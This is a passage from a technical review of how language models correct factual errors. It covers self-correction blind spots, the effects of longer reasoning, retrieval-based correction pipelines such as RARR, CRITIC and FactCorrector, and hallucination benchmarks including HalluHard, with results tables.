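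CorrectBench's HotpotQA questions may also have tested reading more than recall. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% in the baseline condition, which is high for a small model answering from memory. Zhou found that the newer Qwen3-8B got only 63% of HotpotQA questions right on its first attempt, even when the prompt contained ten paragraphs, including the relevant ones. The two studies graded answers differently, but the comparison suggests that the CorrectBench prompts also included source text.

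### Why models miss their own errors

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in different parts of a conversation. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same claim appears as the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have the necessary knowledge.

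Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share of own errors corrected) / (share of user's errors corrected).

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. On the school maths problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error came from the user, but only 18% when it was presented as their own.

Tsui traces the gap to the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. People write these examples as finished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui searched several training sets for words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The typical example in ordinary instruction sets had none. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

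Two interventions support this explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples containing corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. On the school maths problems, the model recovered from 36% of its own errors after training, up from 2%. It also recovered from fewer of the user's errors, 56% instead of 65%, which accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the 14 models.

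These results come from arithmetic, maths and logic, with errors that the researcher had planted or taken from other solutions. The results for facts were much less encouraging. Tsui also took factual errors that two small models had made and presented them as the user's. Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 4 of its 76 errors (5.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 14 of its 130 (10.8%). Changing who appeared to have made a factual error therefore rarely led these models to correct it. Some of the remaining errors may involve facts that the models had learned but couldn't recall, but the test can't identify which.

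### Training a model to revise

If lack of practice causes part of the problem, developers can train models to revise their answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this with SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. SCoRe applies this to answers that the model revises over more than one turn. Successful training should raise the formula's recovery rate, lower its harm rate, or both.

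Training of this kind can only strengthen corrections that the model already makes sometimes. This works for maths problems, where a fresh attempt may find the right method, and for facts that the model recalls only on some attempts. But if the model never learned a person's birthday, it will guess the right date only by luck, and rewarding that guess teaches it that one birthday and no others.

A related experiment on recall fits this account. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason its way to answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 27.1 points on TriviaQA and 12.2 on another set, Natural Questions, but only 1.5 on SimpleQA. A second measure of recall rose by only 9.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA, so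 much of the larger gains may have come from phrasing answers in the expected form.

### Thinking longer instead of checking afterwards

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and can correct themselves along the way. Tsui found little or no self-correction blind spot in most of them, so a separate checking pass may be redundant. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3, which Tie's group classes as a reasoning model, gained little from any correction method. Whether this reasoning also helps with facts depends on how much of it the model already does.

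Turning reasoning on does help models answer factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions each. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out. Reasoning still raised accuracy, and it led to a larger increase in the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. That larger increase helps a user only if the system can identify a correct answer among the samples.

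Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation to find the fact. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

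The content of the reasoning matters too. When a model reasons about a factual question, it often lists related facts, which can help it recall the answer, much as naming a band's other albums might help a person remember the missing one. When the researchers extracted those facts and gave them to the model with reasoning switched off, the model recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Errors can spread in the same way, since the final answer was more likely to be wrong if the model had invented a fact while reasoning.

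In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without search and varied how long the models reasoned. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. Accuracy barely changed for most models, even when their reasoning grew several times longer. The number of wrong answers often changed much more, as these SimpleQA results show.

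| Model | Change in wrong answers with longer thinking, in points of all questions |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Most of these changes came from changes in how often the models answered. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less thinking. In 93% of the cases where longer thinking removed an error from Grok-3 mini, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Longer thinking therefore mainly traded errors against lost answers in both models and added little knowledge.

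In one transcript, longer reasoning turned an unsupported guess into a confident error. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after brief reasoning. With more reasoning, it suggested 2005, referred to a CV and a web page it could not open, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 17% of a much longer text can be a later point than 46% of a short one.

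The researchers extended the thinking of several open models by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. This nearly removed the blind spot on Tsui's maths problems, but it did not consistently improve accuracy on factual questions. Only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made fewer errors on those, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

A result from information theory explains why there must be a limit. However often a system questions a fixed model, everything it learns about the right answer has to come from that model. The final answer therefore can't contain more information about the truth than the model does. This covers long reasoning, repeated sampling and every kind of self-refinement. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model holds *I* units of information about the right one, then

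probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*.

For a birthday that the model never learned, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so any such method will be wrong at least 88% of the time, counting "I don't know" as wrong. The bound is loose, since blind guessing would fail 99.7% of the time. It is also weak for facts that the model has stored, because *I* is then large. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, so recall is the harder problem for such questions.

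That distinction also reconciles the two sets of experiments. Gekhman's group compared reasoning with none, while Zhao's group mostly compared some reasoning with more. Zhao's group notes that turning reasoning on can help, but that the benefit then levels off. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the limit on thinking rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and nothing more at 2,048. For recovering stored facts, the evidence is therefore stronger for a moderate amount of thinking before the answer than for asking the model to reconsider afterwards, although no study here compares the two directly with equal compute.

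Longer thinking is more useful when the model can look things up. Zhao's group gave GPT-5 mini questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers depend on hard-to-find documents. Without a search tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With search, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%.

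## What changes when the correction step consults outside sources?

A search engine or database can supply a fact that the model never learned, so external correction can repair errors that a model checking its own output can only delete. But the system has to find the right document, read it correctly and change only what is wrong. Recent tests suggest that reading is a serious weakness. Checkers accept false claims and also reject true ones, which can lead the rewriter to introduce an error into a correct statement.

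### The pipeline, claim by claim

Most systems follow some version of the six steps below. The table applies them to the draft about Elsa Marling, which had the wrong birthplace and opening year.

| Step | In the Marling draft | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the draft into atomic claims | "Marling was born in Bristol"; "The Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1902" | The splitter drops a claim or removes context it needs |
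| Write a query for each claim | "Where was Elsa Marling born?" | The query repeats the error and finds pages that share it |
| Retrieve passages | A local-history page about Marling | No page covers the fact, or the page is about another Marling |
| Judge support | The page gives Swansea, which contradicts the claim | The checker misreads the passage |
| Edit the draft | "Bristol" becomes "Swansea" | The edit changes correct text or leaves a conclusion that depended on the error |
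| Attach the source | A link to the local-history page | The source is on a related subject but doesn't support the claim |

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a sentence can be partly true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker that treats a compound statement as one claim may accept all of it when the evidence supports only part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error.

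Splitting a claim too finely can make it look supported when it is false. Suppose a draft says that Marling built the first electric lighthouse in Wales. A source may confirm that she built a lighthouse, that it was electric and that it stood in Wales, even if it wasn't the first. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes comparing the retrieved passages with the full claim again, so that support for the fragments alone isn't enough. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that a wrong label on one fragment can also lead to a wrong verdict on the whole claim.

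### FActScore and SAFE: checking without editing

Researchers also use the first four steps on their own to measure factuality. One such measure, FActScore, is the share of claims that one chosen source supports. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported it for biographies, where the source is usually Wikipedia. A true claim that the source doesn't support counts against the model.

Min and colleagues tested how much access to a source helps a model check claims. Human annotators found that 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. When ChatGPT judged the claims from memory, it rated 90% as supported. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, it rated 65% as supported, so the evidence removed most of the overestimate. In most of its remaining mistakes, it accepted unsupported claims.

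SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks each claim against Google search results instead of a fixed collection. *HalluLens* (2025) describes this as a way to keep the reference current. But search results change, so the same answer may get a different score later.

FActScore doesn't penalize missing information, so a corrector could raise the score by deleting every doubtful sentence. A test of correction therefore also has to measure how much of the original information remains.

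### RARR: attribution and preservation

*RARR* (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision; Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses web sources to correct a draft after it is written. Google's PaLM model generates questions about the draft. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. PaLM then compares the answers implied by the passage and the draft, and edits the draft only if they disagree. The system rejects very large edits and attaches up to five passages to the finished text.

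Attribution is the share of sentences that annotators judge fully supported by the attached passages. Preservation is zero if the revision changes what the text was meant to do. Otherwise it is

1 − (edit distance / length of the original),

where the edit distance is the smallest number of characters that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace, and the score can't fall below zero. The two measures pull in opposite directions. Replacing the draft with a copy of a retrieved page would give perfect attribution and almost no preservation, while leaving the draft alone would give perfect preservation and no gain in attribution.

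The table shows results for PaLM's answers to factual questions. EFEC is an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia claims, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that can research and revise its replies.

| Method | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC reached the highest attribution partly by reducing whole passages to one sentence. RARR improved attribution less but kept most of the text. The trade-off between attribution and preservation may be smaller than these results suggest. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%. RARR's low final attribution was therefore due more to its searching and editing than to an unavoidable trade-off.

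A claim attributed to a source can also be false, because the source can be wrong or out of date. In one test, Gao and colleagues used the draft's sentences as search queries. A sentence naming California as the top peach-producing state retrieved an article that also named California. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" retrieved a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

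Some edits were correct but incomplete. RARR changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Revision slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers on questions that required this kind of reasoning, but raised it by about 5% on simple factual questions.

### CRITIC: the same loop with and without search

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly whether any improvement comes from the evidence or from the second pass. A model answers a question, writes search queries to check the answer, reads short extracts from the results, and then criticises and rewrites its answer. It can go through this loop up to three times. The comparison condition kept the prompts but removed the search tool, so the model had to write the "evidence" itself.

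The evaluation used 500 questions from each of three sets. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Model | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| ChatGPT | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |

Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varies only whether the model can look anything up. Search accounted for the entire gain for text-davinci-003 and about 70% of the gain for ChatGPT. ChatGPT gained about 10 points on two of the question sets but only 2.5 on TriviaQA, where its first answers already scored 79.

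Even with search, ChatGPT changed some right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to let it revise only its wrong answers, the average gain rose from 7.7 to 12.4 points.

### CaLM: a second model that sees only the cited documents

In CRITIC, the model that wrote the answer also evaluates the evidence, and it may mistake something it learned in training for something in the source. Suppose it correctly states that the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1904 but cites a page that gives no date. When it checks the citation, it may draw on its training again and accept the page as support.

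*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller model for this check. A large model first answers from five retrieved documents and cites the ones it used. The smaller model then answers the same question from the cited documents alone. If the wording of the two answers overlaps enough, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps only the statements on which the two answers agree, retrieves more documents and runs the large model again.

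A smaller model suits the job of checking citations because it has stored fewer facts and depends more on what it reads. Hsu and colleagues found that within a model family, smaller models usually gained more accuracy as the documents became more relevant. If the cited page lacks a date given in the original answer, a small model is less likely to supply it from memory, and the mismatch reveals the bad citation.

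The comparison covers several verifiers on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers. Each score averages four measures of answer correctness and citation quality. The large model is Google's text-unicorn.

| Verifier | Documents it sees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | Only those cited | 27.5 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | All those given to the large model | 25.6 |
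| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | Only those cited | 26.4 |
| text-unicorn itself | Only those cited | 27.2 |

Hiding the uncited documents from the verifier mattered more than using a different model to verify. Showing the verifier all the documents lowered the score by 1.9 points, while letting text-unicorn check its own answers lowered it by only 0.3. The choice of verifier mattered more when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which scored 22.0 when it checked them itself and 23.7 when the smaller model did. Even a separate verifier is not fully independent, since both models can make the same mistake.

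### News summaries: the source matters more than the search

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested RARR and Chain-of-Verification on 819 news summaries. The dataset's creators had planted errors by changing words, such as "astronomers" to "biologists". GPT-4o mini made the corrections using either its own knowledge, one of three search engines or the original article.

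The table gives RARR's results. A language model scored factuality from 0 to 100, and a separate program estimated how likely each revision was to contradict the correct summary.

| Evidence | Factuality | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 62 | 40% |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 35% |
| Google snippets | 56 | 32% |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 40% |
| Passages from full web pages | 50–51 | 30–32% |
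| The original article | 67 | 19% |

These scores only partly support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that effective correction needs external search. Bing and Google snippets made contradictions less likely, but no search engine raised RARR's factuality score. Only the original article improved both measures. Passages from full pages often added irrelevant material, which made the revisions less likely to either agree with or contradict the correct summary.

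Chain-of-Verification sometimes rewrote drafts so freely that it added new problems. One revision reported the arrest of Ozy Media's chief executive and then stated that there was no information about it. RARR's prompt contained worked examples of small edits, and its revisions stayed closer to the draft. In a small test with 25 readers, people preferred RARR's revisions.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes MECV, a system that checks each claim against text from the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two models from different companies score how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, and a third model rewrites the claim if the average score is above 0.5.

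MECV's reported factuality score is 82, against 60 for RARR with Bing. But RARR's score was taken from the 2025 study, and RARR was not run on the 100 summaries used to test MECV. Those summaries already scored 81 before correction, so most of MECV's apparent advantage over RARR came from differences between the two tests. On the 57 summaries with planted errors, MECV raised factuality only from 67 to 69 and lowered the estimated chance of contradiction from 72% to 69%.

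MECV left all 43 correct summaries unchanged, which is an advantage, but it also left most of the false ones unchanged. The average factual reliability score from human raters still rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, which is hard to explain given how few summaries the system edited.

### FactCorrector: wrong claims fixed, correct claims lost

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) links every claim to all the passages that support or contradict it, including passages retrieved for other claims. It then estimates the probability that each claim is true and passes the doubtful claims and the conflicting evidence to a rewriter.

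On explanatory answers, many with planted errors, FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims by 21 percentage points on average. Having a model correct the answers from memory raised it by 17 points, so outside evidence seems to have added little. The questions came from a public Reddit forum, and the models may have seen similar material in training.

The result was much clearer for biographies. Relative gain is the change in the share of supported claims divided by the average of the shares before and after correction. Averaged over four models, it was 0.39 for FactCorrector and 0.05 for correction from memory. Correcting from memory made the biographies less accurate for two of the models.

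These scores probably overstate how well FactCorrector works, because it keeps a revision only if its own checker scores it higher, and the same checker graded the results. In a small, separate user study of 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 claims and lost about 1.2 per answer. It may have dropped some of the lost claims from the text rather than making them false.

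### How often the checker is wrong

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited the checker's verdicts by hand; in most evaluations, these are simply treated as correct. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, and this loop repeated up to three times. The researchers ran the full set of questions three times with each of four search set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers.

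On the first pass, the checker rejected 606 claims. Fewer than half of them were real errors.

| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| Real error | 284 |
| Correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 |
| Claim supported by a source outside the guideline collection | 50 |
| Claim that followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

The checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and weakened another 17. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker still rejected, and rewriting had introduced 17 of these errors (35%).

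Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but that figure includes only errors in claims the checker still rejected at the end. To look for missed errors, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The results imply that about 3.2% of all accepted claims, or roughly 450, were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. That is about one missed error for every four answers, and more than the 284 errors the checker caught. Because the system rewrites only rejected claims, most of the missed errors probably stayed in the answers.

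The missed errors were small but specific. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Such errors are hard to catch because a passage on the same subject, with nearly the same number, appears to support the answer.

Repeating the process caught more errors. One run flagged 36–41% of the distinct errors the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. But each run appears to have started from a new draft, so some of the errors may not have appeared in every draft.

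A stronger checker helped only partly. When GPT-5.4 used the same passages to recheck the claims that the smaller model had rejected, it confirmed 82% of the real errors but also rejected 48% of the claims that the smaller model had wrongly rejected. If the system had acted only when both models rejected a claim, 61% of the claims it flagged would have been real errors, up from 47% with the smaller model alone. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so this was not the independent check that CaLM aims for.

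### Missing, irrelevant and conflicting sources

A checker can't confirm a fact that its sources lack. The usual remedy is to add a third verdict, "unverifiable", and to rewrite only the claims that a source contradicts. The cardiology system did this, yet it still rejected 50 claims that had support elsewhere, and rewriting often weakened them. RARR tends to keep unverifiable claims, which leaves some hallucinations in the text, while FactCorrector instructs the rewriter to remove them, which can delete true but obscure facts. Adding more sources reduces the problem but makes irrelevant search results more likely.

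An irrelevant source can make a false claim look better supported. RARR changed a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC to say that it aired on MeTV, after finding a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. The false statement now had a source. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a repair method replaced a claim about ambiance with a source sentence about the menu. The test's measure of retained content counted this as a success.

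Checking whether a source contradicts the draft before editing prevents some of these mistakes. When Gao and colleagues removed that check from RARR, the system changed a draft's explanation of how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from ocean currents to ships' ballast water. The passage it used was about invasive species in general and did not contradict the draft. Without the check, average preservation on factual answers, measured by edit distance alone, fell from 90% to 83%, and an automatic measure of attribution also fell. The full system, with the check, still made the MeTV error.

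A source can also contradict a true claim because it follows another convention. One register might date a lighthouse from the completion of its tower in 1903 and another from its opening in 1904. A checker that ignores the difference will change a date that was already right. The 37 cardiology claims that followed another version of a guideline raise a similar problem, although in that case the user may need the update. The system can decide whether to change a claim only if it tracks which edition or definition each source uses.

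When sources conflict, FactCorrector weighs all the evidence together, but this did not reliably protect true claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested it on 100 true claims, each with both supporting and contradicting passages. The right response was to leave every claim alone. With one model, FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims, the same as RAC, a simpler method that corrects each claim using only that claim's own documents. FactCorrector did slightly better than RAC with a second model (78% against 73%) and worse with a third (60% against 77%).

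### Claims that never reach the checker

The pipeline can't correct a claim that the splitter fails to extract. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about veterinary medicine, researchers inspected 120 randomly chosen pieces of text and the claims extracted from them. They found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an unclear pronoun, but no missing claims. Correcting the flawed splits changed the average score over the whole sample by only 0.006. Given the sample size, the true rate of missing claims is probably below about 2.5% for text of this kind.

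A system can also miss claims at the next step, when it writes the questions it uses to search for evidence. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 of RARR's drafts and found that the questions covered every aspect of the text in just over 80% of them. In the others, the system never searched for evidence on at least part of the draft.

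## How much does evidence supplied beforehand help, and where does it fail?

Evidence supplied beforehand helps most when a question has a short answer that some document states outright. In 2025, a model with web search could answer about 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Long, detailed answers are harder to get right. In HalluHard, a 2026 test that asks models to cite sources for their factual claims, the best model with search had a hallucination rate of 30%. Search removes most invented sources, but models still attribute details to real sources that don't contain them, answer questions even when the documents they're given lack the answer, and repeat documents' errors.

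### From question to answer in five steps

A RAG system has two main components, a retriever that finds text and a generator, the language model, that uses the text to answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which paired a language model with an index of Wikipedia passages. A typical system works like this:

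1. Index: software splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores them in searchable form.
2. Query: the system turns the user's question into a search query.
3. Rank: it scores the passages against the query and keeps the best few.
4. Insert: it places those passages in the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them.
5. Answer: the model writes its reply, often with citations.

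Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, sort retrieval methods into sparse, dense and other kinds. Sparse retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors, long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector **q** and the passage's vector **d**:

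score = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

Suppose a user asks when the Carrow Point lighthouse, from the earlier example, opened. A sparse search will find pages that contain "Carrow Point" but may miss one where the answer appears only as "Marling's light first shone in 1904". A dense search can match that sentence by meaning, but it may also return a page about the opening of another lighthouse. Both methods score passages by their resemblance to the question, so a passage can score highly without containing the answer.

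Indexing can cause errors too. A local history might say that builders finished the tower in 1903 and begin the next paragraph with "It opened the following year." If indexing splits these paragraphs into separate passages and the retriever returns only the first, a model asked when the tower opened receives only the 1903 date, which is a year too early.

In the basic design, software runs a single search on every question, without input from the model. Igbekele and Daramola call this static and contrast it with agentic RAG, in which the model takes part in the search. A chatbot with a web search tool is agentic. The model decides whether to search, writes the queries, chooses which results to open, and can search again if the first results are poor, which a fixed pipeline can't do. But it can also skip a search that it needed or stop at the first plausible page. A test of a model with a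 search tool therefore measures both how well it searches and how well it reads the results.

A simple formula separates failures of searching from failures of reading. Let *s* be the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, *w*₁ the share of those questions that the model gets wrong, and *w*₂ the share it gets wrong when the text lacks the answer. Then

share of wrong answers = *s* *w*₁ + (1 − *s*) *w*₂.

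Suppose the search succeeds for 80% of questions, and the model gets 5% of those wrong and 50% of the rest. It then gets 14% of all questions wrong, and 10 of those 14 percentage points come from questions where the search failed. Raising the search's success rate to 90% lowers the total to 9.5%. Keeping the same search but teaching the model to decline more often, so that it gets only 10% wrong when the search fails, lowers the total to 6%. Polat and colleagues supplied the correct reference facts, which is equivalent to a search that always succeeds, but a real search can fail.

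### Short questions and supplied documents

Supplying evidence beforehand can greatly improve accuracy on SimpleQA. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that gpt-5-thinking got 55% of answers right and 40% wrong without browsing. With web search, the same model got 95.1% right, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Little room for improvement remains because some of the benchmark's items are faulty. Long answers on well-documented topics also leave little room for improvement. *HALLUHARD* notes that even without browsing, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers.

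*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) separately tests some of the skills that a search-based answer combines. According to Google DeepMind, the Grounding test measures whether a response is based entirely on a long document in the prompt and combines the document's information correctly. The Parametric test asks factual questions without tools, and the Search test gives the model a search tool. The table shows four models' accuracy in percent, with 95% margins of about 2 points either way.

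| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

The tests use different questions, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the effect of search. Comparing models within one column is safer. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 13 points on recall and 20 on search but scored 5 points lower on grounding, or keeping to a document. Grok 4 came close to GPT-5 on search but trailed it by 15 points on grounding. A model can therefore be good at finding information and still add things that its source doesn't contain, and a newer model won't necessarily do this less.

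Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google built the benchmark its own model leads, but credits the researchers with using outside data and keeping some of the questions private. That conflict of interest matters less for the grounding result, because it compares two Google models and the older one did better.

### HalluHard: claims with sources

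Each SimpleQA question tests one fact. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that is closer to how people use chatbots and stays hard when the model can search. They prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Domain experts reviewed the questions. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

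The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, so the models could have seen them in training. Half of the papers are well known, with more than 1,000 citations, and half are obscure, with 5 to 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those from NICE, which issues guidance to England's health service.

An automated judge then checks the answers:

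1. It extracts atomic claims, each with the source that the model cited.
2. It searches the web for the source and for other evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough.
3. It opens web pages and PDF files in full and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source is real and correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

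If those steps don't settle a claim, the judge passes it to a language model that runs its own web searches. Reading the full text is the main advance over SAFE, which uses only the short extracts on a search results page. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. A checker that only confirmed the citation would have missed the error, because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

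To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three citation subjects and drew five claims from each answer, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. For programming, the judge instead gives one verdict on each of 600 answers, and looks for code that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models the researchers tested both ways.

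| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT's by 29%. Those averages combine a programming figure that counts whole answers with figures that count claims. On the three citation subjects alone, Claude's average fell from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT's from 60.9% to 45.7%.

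Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its citation fails, even if the claim is true, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of Claude's claims were false. Without search, a model has to produce both a fact and a paper that states it, which is much harder than producing the fact alone. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations for facts the model could already state. In this report's terms, HalluHard measures faithfulness to cited sources and provides only indirect evidence about factuality.

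The rate rose with search in two cases in the table, by 3.3 points for Claude on programming and by 2.1 points for GPT on law. Both increases are small enough to be chance. With 600 answers in each condition, the difference for programming has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, and with some 1,500 claims, the margin for law is about 3.5. Answers from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so the real margins are wider. The results don't show that search made either model worse, but they suggest that it did little for GPT on law. The researchers drew most of the legal questions from bar exams and similar sets, and many require the model to apply a well-known rule to invented facts, so there may be no page that states the answer.

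Only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were tested with search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models had no built-in search. Newer models have since replaced both, so the measured error rates are out of date. The kinds of error that remained with search are more likely to carry over to the newer models.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

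On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's.

Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support.

| Research questions | False reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported |
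|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search replaced GPT's false references with real ones, but it barely changed how often a real source failed to support what the model had written, which was still almost half of all claims. About 94% of the citations now exist, so a reader who checks only for that would miss most of the unsupported claims.

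Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model might have had little more than a title and an extract. Second, Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT cited research papers more often. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from picking sources it could read.

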